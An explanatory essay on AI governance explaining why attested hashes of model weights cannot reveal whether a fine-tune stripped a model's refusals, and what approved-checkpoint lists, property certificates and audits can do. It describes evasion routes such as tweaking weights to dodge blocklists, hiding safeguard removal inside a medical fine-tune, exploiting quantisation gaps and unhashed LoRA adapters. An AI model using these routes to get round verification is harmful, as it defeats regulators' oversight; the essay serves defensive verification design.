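# Why weight hashes cannot tell a safe fine-tune from a safeguard-removing one

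## What does attestation of model weights prove, and who would rely on it?

Attestation of model weights lets someone check remotely which AI model a computer has loaded. Hardware in the computer calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with one they already know. Duddu and He (2026) note in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that customers can already rent suitable processors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Several groups have proposed using attestation for AI governance, so that a regulator or a rival state could check what a company or government is running without taking its word for it or receiving a copy of the model.

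Such a checker might want to know whether a model still refuses the dangerous requests its developers trained it to refuse. A changed hash doesn't show this, because any change to the model changes the hash, and people often change models for ordinary reasons.

### Weights, fine-tunes and refusals

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model puts out for a given input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs on a large body of examples improve. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, stored in one or more files that someone can copy, load and run.

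*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as radiological images for a model meant to help with radiology. People also call the resulting model "a fine-tune". Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than pre-training, so many people who could never build a large model from scratch can do it.

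Refusals come from the same kind of training. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training shifts the weights towards answers that they rate well. Developers add adversarial training, constructing trick prompts and training the model to handle those properly too. The trained model usually declines to explain how to build a bomb. That refusal comes from the same weights that produce everything else the model does, and the checkpoint contains no separate rule about bombs that an inspector could look up. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

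A filter, another kind of safeguard, is a separate program that screens what users send to the model or what the model sends back. It belongs to the surrounding system, such as ChatGPT, rather than to a model inside it, such as GPT-5. An operator can switch a filter off without changing the weights, so a fingerprint of the weights would stay the same. Trained refusals are part of the checkpoint, but whoever holds the checkpoint can train them away. This is why Bengio and colleagues warn that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, which anybody may download. A developer can do the same to its own model, with more skill and more chips than a downloader has.

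### What a hash is

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short value of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. Duddu and He use a standard function called SHA-256, which returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, even for a model with nine billion weights. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice a digest identifies one exact file.

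Attestation is meant to tie a digest of model weights to what a particular machine has loaded. Without it, an operator could copy the digest of a well-behaved model from a public web page and send it to the regulator while running something else.

### One attestation, step by step

The machine needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's administrators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the two properties that matter: the TEE encrypts its memory so outsiders cannot read it, and it keeps a running measurement of what it has loaded. In this field, measuring something means computing its digest.

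1. At the factory, the maker arranges for the chip to hold a private signing key that never leaves the hardware, and vouches for the matching public key with a certificate.
2. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. In the example that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, work through for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. The chain can go on to the application.
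3. The application loads the weights into protected memory and hashes them.
4. The verifier, the party that wants to know, sends a nonce: a random number that it has never used before.
5. The hardware signs the digest and the nonce together and sends back the result.
6. The verifier checks that the signature is valid and that the certificates lead back to the maker, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the digest equals a reference value it already holds.

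Duddu and He write the signed statement as

σ = Signₛₖ(Hash(weights), nonce)

where sk is the chip's private key. The nonce prevents the operator from recording an honest attestation on Monday and sending it again on Friday with a different model in memory. It shows only that the *signing* happened after the challenge, though. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine may have produced the values it signs long before. This matters for large models, because hashing them is slow. On a server with an Nvidia H100 chip, Duddu and He needed between 58 and 65 seconds to hash each of three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights, so their design does it once at start-up and reuses the digest afterwards. The verifier then relies on the TEE's isolation for the assurance that nobody has altered the weights since. The running cost is small: in their tests, the recurring measurements and hardware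 signatures added less than 0.2 per cent to the computing time.

Real systems may lack step 3. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attesting the model requires someone to build measurement of the model file into the process, and not all deployments do. A machine can produce a valid attestation that covers its firmware and operating system but not the model.

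Someone also has to supply the reference value in step 6. Birkholz and colleagues give this job to a separate role, the reference value provider, typically a manufacturer, and mention that other documents speak of "known-good values". The check may be for equality with one value or for membership in a set, which for models would be a list of approved checkpoints. Their introduction speaks of systems verified to be "in a good state (for some value of 'good')", and because the protocol only compares digests, someone must decide beforehand which digests are good. An operating system's vendor can do that because it wrote the code and ships the same version to everyone. If an operator fine-tuned a model last night, the operator may be the only party that has seen its digest.

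If every check passes, the verifier knows that a genuine chip from a given maker, running given code, had loaded the file with a given digest, and that the chip signed a statement to this effect after the verifier requested one. This proof covers only that machine, and another machine may hold a different model.

### Who would rely on it

Two parties face each other in all of this. The operator controls the training runs, the weights and the machines. The verifier wants assurance about what the operator trained or runs. (Birkholz and colleagues further separate the verifier, who appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the appraisal. A regulator could well be both.)

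Some proposals are designed for use between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could sign claims about what the chip has done. Rival governments could then show each other, without opening their data centres, that they were keeping to an agreement. The paper also suggests that a developer could let another country run its model on that country's own chips, confident that the host could not modify the model or remove its safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar relation between a "Prover" and a "Verifier". For each job, the Prover declares whether it is training a model or using one, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data. Software on the machines certifies a log, and the Verifier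 tests the log later.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme for regulators and ordinary customers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a safety test on a model and publishes a signed statement that binds the model's digest to its score. When a customer later sends a question, a TEE checks that the model it has loaded has the digest from the audit, and stops if it does not. This gives the customer evidence that the answer came from the model that passed the test.

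The verifier with the most at stake may be a company's own board or staff, or the legislature of the country where it operates. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises this concern in examining how a small group might use AI to seize power. The report argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a check on power throughout history. AI systems that could replace these people would remove this check if they simply obeyed whoever was in charge. The report names three dangers: AI workforces openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful systems. One remedy it proposes is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. The people constrained by this training could try to undo it, so the report treats insiders,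 especially senior executives, as the most significant threat. This reasoning is based on scenarios and assumes AI far more capable than existed when the report appeared in April 2025. The two dangers that concern loyalty also assume that governments and armies have deployed such systems, but exclusive access would be dangerous even without that. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections. It expects that removing them would at least be difficult, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists whom a modest obstacle would deter.

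Fine-tuning is an obvious way for such a leader to get around a trained refusal, because whoever controls the training and the weights can retrain the model to obey. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that acts against its original specification, and that technical staff fine-tune models constantly in their research. At the time of the report, employees of AI companies already had access to "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails.

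One of Forethought's countermeasures is to take a digital fingerprint of the model by hashing its weights immediately after training, store the digest in several safe places, and check regularly that it has not changed. This works well for a model that nobody is supposed to alter, and attestation improves on it by letting an outsider make the check. If the digest matches, the operator has not retrained the model on that machine, and its refusals have not changed since the original hash. The check is less useful when the operator has good reasons to alter the model.

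### Two fine-tunes of one model

Suppose an operator has a base model, which here means a finished model, already trained to refuse some requests, that serves as the starting point for further training. The verifier knows the hash of its weights and is satisfied with its behaviour. The operator then fine-tunes two copies separately.

A hospital asked for Job A, which trains the model on clinical notes and textbooks to teach it medical vocabulary. The fine-tuned model still refuses what the base model refused.

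Job B trains the model on requests that the base model refuses, each paired with an answer that complies. The resulting model may comply with such requests from everyone, or only under some condition, such as when a request contains a certain phrase. Either result counts as a safeguard-removing fine-tune.

Suppose also that the hardware works. The TEE has no leaks, the maker is honest, the signature is genuine, and the code that hashed the weights is the code that runs them. In practice these are large assumptions. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* acknowledges that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier but does not remove the need for it. Duddu and He exclude attacks that exploit physical leakage from the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their own device may have to compromise on security. But a hardware fault could only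 reduce what the verifier learns, so it makes sense to ask first how much a *true* attestation would show.

The operator loads the two new models on two machines, and the verifier challenges both. Each machine returns a valid signature over a digest that the verifier has never seen and that doesn't match the base model's. The operator says both models are medical fine-tunes. The verifier has to decide whether anything in the attestations can distinguish job A from job B. If nothing can, the verifier has to decide whether it would help for the operator to also attest the data, code and settings used in each job, or something else.

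## Why does a hash say nothing about how a model will behave?

The two attestations differ meaningfully only in their digests, so any information that distinguishes job A from job B would have to be in those 256 bits. But a cryptographic hash can only be used to test whether two files are identical. If two digests differ, you can't tell from them how much the files differ or in what way.

Designers of hash functions try to ensure that similar files don't have similar digests. Otherwise, a forger could start with a file whose digest nearly matched the target and improve it step by step. In a good hash function, flipping one bit of a file flips about half the bits of the digest, which for SHA-256 means about 128 of the 256. The digests of two unrelated files also differ in about 128 bits, because each pair of bits has an even chance of matching. So the base model's digest should differ in about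 128 bits from the digest of the medical fine-tune, the safeguard-removing fine-tune, or an unrelated photograph.

Hashing a model in pieces reveals slightly more than hashing it whole. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, build a Merkle tree by hashing each block of the model, then hashing the digests together in groups until one remains. A verifier who sees the whole tree can tell which layers a fine-tune changed. However, the operator chooses which layers a fine-tune may change, and can choose the same ones for a safe fine-tune and for one that removes safeguards.

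### What the verifier learns from a new digest

Suppose the verifier thinks, before seeing the digest, that there is one chance in twenty that the operator ran job B and otherwise it ran job A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the odds after seeing a digest d:

P(B | d) / P(A | d) = [P(d | B) / P(d | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

P(d | B) is the probability of getting this digest if the job was B. The likelihood ratio, P(d | B) / P(d | A), measures how many times more probable the digest is under B than under A. We can model the hash as a random function, which gives every new file a digest by tossing 256 fair coins. A digest that the verifier has never seen then has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ under either job, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19.

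The verifier may still learn something from the circumstances. If the operator normally submits its medical fine-tunes for approval, a digest that matches no submission is suspicious, but only because of what the verifier knows about the operator's habits. The digest is also very informative if the verifier can calculate it independently, either from its own copy of the weights or by reproducing the medical training bit for bit. A match would then leave little doubt about which file the machine had loaded.

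SHA-256 is a fixed procedure rather than a series of coin tosses, but the digests of models that refuse dangerous requests are still unlikely to cluster, because the same behaviour can be stored in so many different files. Current language models are mostly transformers, neural networks whose feed-forward layers each contain many hidden units working side by side. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the order of the numbers in the file but not what the layer computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the general rule that the rows of the layer's first weight matrix and the columns of its second must be reordered in the same way. A layer with just 58 hidden units has more possible orders (58!, or about 2.4 × 10⁷⁸) than there are SHA-256 digests (2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷), and the layers of large models have thousands of units. Every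 behaviour, good or bad, can therefore be stored in far more files than there are digests. Unless SHA-256 has a flaw that would ruin it for other purposes too, the digests of those files should be spread over the whole range.

### The same behaviour under a new digest

A changed digest can also raise a false alarm. Engineers often save the same weights in another file format because a different program has to load them. The numbers are identical but the bytes around them are not, so a hash of the file changes. (A verifier could avoid this by hashing the numbers in an agreed order instead.)

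Precision is harder to standardise. To save memory, operators often round each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4, which engineers call quantisation. This changes nearly every number in the file, and so changes the digest. A well-made quantised model usually still behaves much like the original, though a verifier shouldn't assume that it refuses the same requests. Spoczynski and Melara list quantisation, fine-tuning and pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) as changes after which someone must measure and sign the model again. They estimate that a typical production deployment may have to verify dozens of model variants a day. Most of those new digests would have innocent explanations.

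This also weakens a blocklist, a published set of digests of models that nobody may run. Suppose a regulator lists every checkpoint known to have lost its refusals. An operator with one of them can change the last bit of a single weight, which barely changes the model's answers but produces a digest that isn't on the list. Antivirus software has long had the same problem. Route Fifty's *Approximate matching can help find needles in haystacks* (2014) describes malware that changes form to hide itself, so that a one-to-one match with known files is no longer enough. A blocklist of digests would still catch someone who downloads a listed model and runs it unchanged, but not an operator who knows about the list and spends a minute altering the weights.

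### Would a fingerprint that preserves similarity help?

The obvious fix is a fingerprint that changes only a little when the file changes a little. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014) defines the general method and was written for NIST, the US agency that also publishes the SHA-256 standard. A program extracts features from each file and condenses them into a similarity digest. It then compares two digests and returns a score between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary hashing shows only whether two files are identical.

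This would help with blocklists, since a listed model with one altered bit would still score close to 1. But Breitinger and colleagues warn that the method is much less useful for approving files, because malicious content can closely resemble harmless content. In their example, an ssh server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, has a secret way in for an attacker but still approximately matches the regular version. Job B's model may likewise be nearly the same file as the base model but differ in the part the verifier cares about.

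Comparing the bytes would work badly for weights anyway, because a fine-tune can nudge every number slightly and so change bytes throughout the file. A better fingerprint would treat the weights as numbers. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use one as part of a system for proving what data went into a model, which combines records of every training step with occasional replays. They call it a sketch, and they compute it in three steps:

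1. For each weight matrix θ, fix a random matrix Q with far fewer columns than θ has. The columns of Q are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.
2. Multiply the two to get r = θQ. If θ has 1,000 rows of 4,000 weights and Q has 40 columns, r has 1,000 rows of 40 numbers.
3. Hash r, and combine the hashes for all the matrices into one digest.

If a fine-tune adds a change Δ to the weights θ, the product r changes by exactly ΔQ, because (θ + Δ)Q = θQ + ΔQ. A small change to the weights can therefore move r only a little. If the change is chosen without regard to Q, the squared length of ΔQ will on average be 40/4,000, or 1 per cent, of the squared length of Δ. A verifier who held r for both the base model and the fine-tune could therefore estimate how far the training had moved the weights without seeing them.

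Liu and Sharma use the sketch r only to check that a checkpoint is the one in the training record, and it does this well. They hash r before recording it, which destroys the similarity again. They prove that, in exact arithmetic, any change to a row that leaves r the same must alter more weights in that row than Q has columns, so at least 41 in the example. They also trained a small model to change its answers to chosen text while trying to keep the sketch unchanged, and the sketch detected every attempt they plotted. The method doesn't address whether the identified model is safe.

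A regulator could still ask operators to publish r unhashed. This would be useful if the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights indicated how much fine-tuning had changed the model's refusals.

### Why distance between weights does not measure safety

Small changes can have large effects on refusals. A common and cheap way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a change built from two thin matrices, B and A:

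W′ = W + (α/r)BA

α is a scaling factor. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and it limits how many independent directions the change can have. At rank 1, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix depends on only 8,192 numbers, although the matrix holds nearly 17 million weights.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used this method to *add* refusals to three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, training them on harmful requests paired with refusals. A rank-1 change was enough to match the safety of full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. In the largest model, full fine-tuning produced changes with a stable rank (roughly the number of directions over which a change is spread) of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Changes of very different rank therefore made the models about equally safe. Undoing a rank-1 change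 is itself a rank-1 change, so one more such change would return the models trained this way to versions without the added refusals.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals unintentionally. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used just 100 harmless examples to fine-tune models that had refused nearly all harmful test requests. In the worst case, the model then complied with 86 per cent of the requests, while its accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. To explain this, they measured how strongly small weight changes in different directions affected each ability. The most sensitive directions accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, against 27 per cent for science questions. A small weight change in the wrong direction can therefore severely damage refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

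An operator might even prepare a model so that very little further training makes it much less safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a model prepared this way, for which a single training step on harmless data was enough.

Two sets of weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. In a transformer's attention layers, which let the model relate each word to others, the data pass through a "value" matrix W_V and later an "output" matrix W_O. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the layer's output unchanged, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. In the simplest case, R flips the sign of every number in both matrices. The model's output stays the same, but the new matrices are twice as far from the old ones as matrices full of zeros would be. Attention layers also have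 several "heads" working in parallel, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that these, like the hidden units, can be reordered without changing the output.

Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't flip all the signs, and a fingerprint could be designed to ignore such rewritings, but attempts so far are partial. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which develops a way to represent models of different designs by their weights, notes that LoRA's two thin matrices can also be rewritten without changing the model, as long as their product BA stays the same. Its method accounts for reorderings but not for the other ways of rewriting these matrices. It also doesn't cover equivalences that depend on the particular weights. For instance, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing connections can take any value without affecting the model.

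Even within one ordinary training run, the distance the weights move is a poor guide to the model's safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards a "danger direction", which they had found by training another copy on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, but the model's safety score only fell from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. A verifier who set a limit on distance would have to know how far the weights can move before safety collapses, and this may differ from model to model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that the number of directions involved in refusing depends on how developers trained the refusals. Models that learned to open their refusals in more varied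 ways can use more directions to refuse. This fragility isn't a fixed property of language models, so one distance limit is unlikely to suit them all.

### Could the direction of a change give it away?

The work on danger directions suggests measuring a change's direction as well as its size. This is more promising, but an unhashed sketch would still be misleading. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tune that weakened refusals with a closely matched harmless one and with two that used openly harmful data. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

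| Compared with | Refusal-weakening change | Matched harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| First openly harmful change | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Second openly harmful change | 0.14 | 0.11 |

A verifier who sorted fine-tunes by their nearest neighbour would have grouped the refusal-weakening one with the harmless one. The researchers could distinguish the two only by looking at the 5 per cent of weights where they differed most. In those weights, the similarity between the two changes fell from 0.62 to −0.06, and the refusal-weakening change was somewhat closer than the harmless one to both harmful changes. But to choose those weights, the researchers needed both changes in full, including a harmless one made from the same source examples and answers, which a verifier checking a single unknown fine-tune does not have.

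There is also probably no single direction of weight change to watch for. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), which tries to restore the safety of LoRA fine-tunes by editing their weights, finds that no single fixed direction can repair an arbitrary fine-tune. Most of the experiments here used models far smaller than the largest now in use, so the numbers may not carry over. But they are enough to show that a short distance between weights, or a harmless-looking neighbour, should not be treated as evidence of safety.

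An operator can also hide the removal of safeguards inside a legitimate fine-tune. Suppose medical training moves the weights 10 units from the base model, and a second round of training, which removes the refusals, moves the weights 1 unit at right angles to the first change. The total distance is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. The overall direction hardly changes either, and the model has still learned its medical vocabulary. Researchers examine weight changes for signs of what a model has learned, but they need the weights themselves and some idea of what to look for.

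### What a verifier could attach to the digest

Breitinger and colleagues describe another kind of fingerprint, the perceptual hash, which matches pictures that look alike even if their files have little in common. The equivalent for a language model would have to match models that behave alike. Computing it would require running the model on a set of requests and recording the answers, which amounts to testing it.

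The hardware attests which bits the machine loaded, but the verifier wants to know how the model will behave. No way of hashing the weights closes this semantic gap. Any claim about behaviour has to come from another source, and the hash can then tie that claim to one exact file.

One option is a property certificate, a signed statement that the model with a given digest has a stated property, such as having passed a particular refusal test. *Attestable Audits* proposes something similar, binding a safety score to a model's digest. The alternative is a process certificate, which states that the operator produced the weights with this digest by training a given base model on given data with given code and settings. A verifier using a property certificate depends on the test having included the right questions, while one using a process certificate has to work out from the record what the training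 would have taught the model.

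## What can a list of approved checkpoints do, and what does it cost?

A verifier with a property certificate can accept a digest it has never seen if it trusts the certificate's signer. A regulator could collect such certificates into an approved list and require machines to load only the models on it. Security researchers debated the same arrangement for ordinary software about twenty years ago, and most of their objections apply to AI models too.

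### The precedent in ordinary software

By 2004 some laptops contained a security chip that could sign hashes of the programs the computer had started. A film distributor could ask for these hashes and send a film only if they matched those of software it had approved. Critics called this binary attestation because it identified the exact program files, or binaries, on a machine.

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) mainly objects that binary attestation does not check a program's behaviour. A film distributor may want to know whether a program follows a policy, such as not copying the film. Attestation only identifies the program, so the distributor has to trust the vendor's claim that it follows the policy. A program with a known hash can still have bugs.

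Updates make the list hard to maintain. Vendors release patches constantly, and users may install any subset of them. Twenty optional patches give 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and each can have its own hash. Haldar and colleagues expected approved lists to lag behind permanently. They also thought some users might delay patches so their machines would still match the list.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried about competition. A distributor can't examine every combination of hardware and software, so it would probably approve a few popular ones and shut out people who use Linux. Binary attestation also reveals a machine's exact software to whoever asks, which helps an attacker.

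*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) nevertheless calls the method "practical and efficient" where configurations are fairly stable, as when a company manages its own machines and allows only a few set-ups. Haldar and colleagues make a similar exception for cash machines. An AI developer's public releases are few enough to resemble these cases, but its internal fine-tunes are too numerous.

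### Two remedies

Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed attesting a program's behaviour directly, which they called semantic remote attestation. They modified the Java virtual machine, a program that runs other programs and can observe what they do. In one trial, the modified machine ran a simple file-sharing program while a "protocol watcher", supplied by the remote party, inspected each outgoing message. The watcher checked that any computer address the program announced was its own and that any file it offered existed. These checks caused no measurable delay. With or without them, 5,000 exchanges took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds.

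The remote party still needed an ordinary signed hash of the virtual machine and its libraries, because a modified virtual machine could approve anything. The method therefore needs a short list of approved checkers, but no list of the programs they check.

It is hard to see how to do this for trained refusals. The researchers could write exact rules for addresses and files, but nobody has an equally exact rule for "complies with a dangerous request". They also relied on structure that Java code keeps, such as data types, and thought ordinary machine code was too low-level for this kind of analysis. A file of weights has even less structure to analyse. A watcher could filter the model's answers instead, but that would not show whether the model itself still refuses.

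Sadeghi and Stüble's remedy, property-based attestation, hands the problem to a trusted third party (TTP). The third party examines a configuration S₀ and, if it has the property P, issues a property certificate:

cert(sk_TTP, S₀, P)

where sk_TTP is the third party's private signing key. In the simplest version, the machine's security chip checks three things: that the signature is valid, that P is the property the verifier asked about, and that S₀ matches what the chip measured at start-up. It then signs a statement that the machine has property P. The verifier doesn't learn S₀, so it can't favour one vendor's product over an equally secure rival. After a patch, the third party must issue a new certificate, but the verifier can go on asking for the same property. Bechtold, in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, thought this easier to implement than the semantic approach and suitable for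 more applications.

The third party still has to find out whether S₀ has P. Sadeghi and Stüble leave that question outside the scope of their paper, and say that determining such properties is in practice "difficult, if not impossible". They suggest something like the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products against published requirements. Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, in *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, list three ways to establish a property: control the program as it runs, analyse its code, or rely on somebody else's certificate. Whoever signs the certificate must still have established the property by some other method. Chen and colleagues also note that certifiers are commonly liable only for intentional misbehaviour, and not for weaknesses they failed to detect.

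A certificate can give people a conclusion about a model's behaviour that they couldn't have reached themselves, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the examination that produced it.

### Building the list for models

For checkpoints, the procedure would be:

1. An evaluator tests the checkpoint, for example by sending it requests that it ought to refuse.
2. The evaluator signs the result together with the checkpoint's digest.
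3. Whoever keeps the list adds the digest if the result meets a published standard.
4. Each machine hashes a model before loading it, and loads nothing whose digest is missing from the list.

*Attestable Audits* provides working software for much of this. It is designed for a developer that won't show its weights to the auditor, and an auditor that won't show its questions to the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass. Each of its three protocols runs in a fresh TEE.

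**Prepare** is an optional protocol that compresses a model too big for the TEE. The TEE starts from publicly known software, generates a new key pair, and attests the software and the public key. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model M, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE rounds the weights to produce a smaller model M_q, hashes both models, and signs a statement that the model with the second hash was made from the model with the first. It then publishes the statement in a public transparency log.

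In an audit, the developer sends the TEE the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test code from tampering with the rest of the system. It then publishes the score with a signed statement that ties it to the digests of the model, the code and the questions.

For inference, a new TEE downloads these statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the digest doesn't match. A user can then send an encrypted question and receive the answer with a signed statement covering the model, the question, the answer and the audit score.

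The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them toxic). For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU).

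| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's headline figure, that its method costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Generating 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the enclave would take about 15 hours, against 8 minutes on the GPU. The researchers attribute this mostly to running the model without a GPU, and think a version using GPUs with built-in TEEs might cost as little as five times the ordinary price. But at the time, such a TEE couldn't span several GPUs, which limited the size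 of the model.

The prototype demonstrates the procedure more than it tests safety. Only about 1.8 per cent of ToxicChat's messages are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so the 500 would include about nine. A regulator would need a much more demanding test, but could run it with the same protocol.

The software also does not perform step 3. During inference, the TEE checks that the model is the one that received the score, and would also load a model with a terrible score. A user could read the score and decide not to use the model. But if the people at risk are not the users, someone has to decide which scores are good enough and make the machines enforce that decision.

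### Does an audit of a compressed model cover the original?

The Prepare protocol lets a developer audit the compressed model M_q and then deploy the full model M. The signed link is evidence that M_q was made from M. The researchers call the audit of M_q "a valid approximation". They tested compression outside the enclave and found 10 toxic answers out of 500 at 2 bits per weight, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits.

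That is reassuring about the average effect of compression on an ordinary model, but it is much weaker evidence when the operator wants the two versions to differ. The signed link proves that the TEE ran a particular rounding procedure, and the operator can run the same procedure privately before submitting anything. The operator could keep adjusting the full-precision model until it complied with dangerous requests but its rounded version refused them. How difficult this would be depends on the model and the procedure, but the signed link does not prevent it. If the operator may be hostile, the evaluator should test the exact version that people will use.

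The link is still useful after both versions have passed. If the evaluator later finds a fault in the original, they can use the log to find the compressed versions that came from it and need rechecking.

### Property cards

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, had already built a more general system for signed claims about models. Developers often publish a "model card", a short document giving a model's training data, intended uses and test scores, and readers have to trust that it is accurate. Laminator measures some of these properties inside a TEE and signs the results. For accuracy, the signature covers

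Hash(M), Hash(D), a

where M is the model, D is the set of test questions and a is the score. Including D prevents the developer from reporting a score on easy questions as if it came from the standard test. The hash can't show that D is a *good* test, so Duddu and colleagues rely on an outside body to certify the test set. A verifier can chain these statements together: a respected body endorses these questions, this model scored 92 per cent on them, and this answer came from this model.

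Signing adds little computation. Asokan reports in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that Laminator adds at most 0.35 per cent to the running time of evaluations. But the models tested were small classifiers, the largest with under 15 million weights, and the design can't run large language models efficiently.

### What the list blocks

Suppose every machine the operator could use to serve a model loads only models whose digests are on the approved list. If the operator runs job B, the fine-tune that removes the model's refusals, the resulting model won't load because nobody has approved its digest. The small alterations that defeat a list of forbidden models don't get around this list, because each produces another unapproved digest.

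With a list of approved checkpoints, the operator can no longer run job B and quietly deploy the result. To deploy it, the operator has to get the model past an evaluator or gain control of the list or the machines. The list also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Encryption could enforce some of this, and companies have begun building tools for it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released as a developer preview. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until the machine that will run them provides evidence of its hardware and of the program requesting the decryption key. A separate service, the key broker, releases the key only if that evidence meets conditions set by the model's builder. OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on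 AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

The system is meant to protect a builder's model from its customers, but here the builder is the suspect. Withholding a key can keep a customer from running an approved model on an unapproved machine, but the operator made the weights of job B's model itself and needs no key to run them. To block that model, the machine must reject unlisted weights even when they arrive unencrypted.

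### What must be listed besides the weights

LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning, creates a loophole. It learns a small change to the base weights. The operator can merge that change into the weights, which gives them a new digest, or keep it in a separate file called an adapter, which the serving program applies when it runs the model. If the machine hashes only the base weights, it will report the approved digest while running job B's model.

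So the list must cover adapters too, each paired with a particular base model, because an adapter that is harmless on one model may be harmful on another. An operator can also apply several adapters at once, and tests on each adapter alone wouldn't show what they do together. Twenty adapters for one base model allow over a million combinations, just as 20 patches did for ordinary software. The safe rule is to approve specific combinations of base model and adapters and reject all others.

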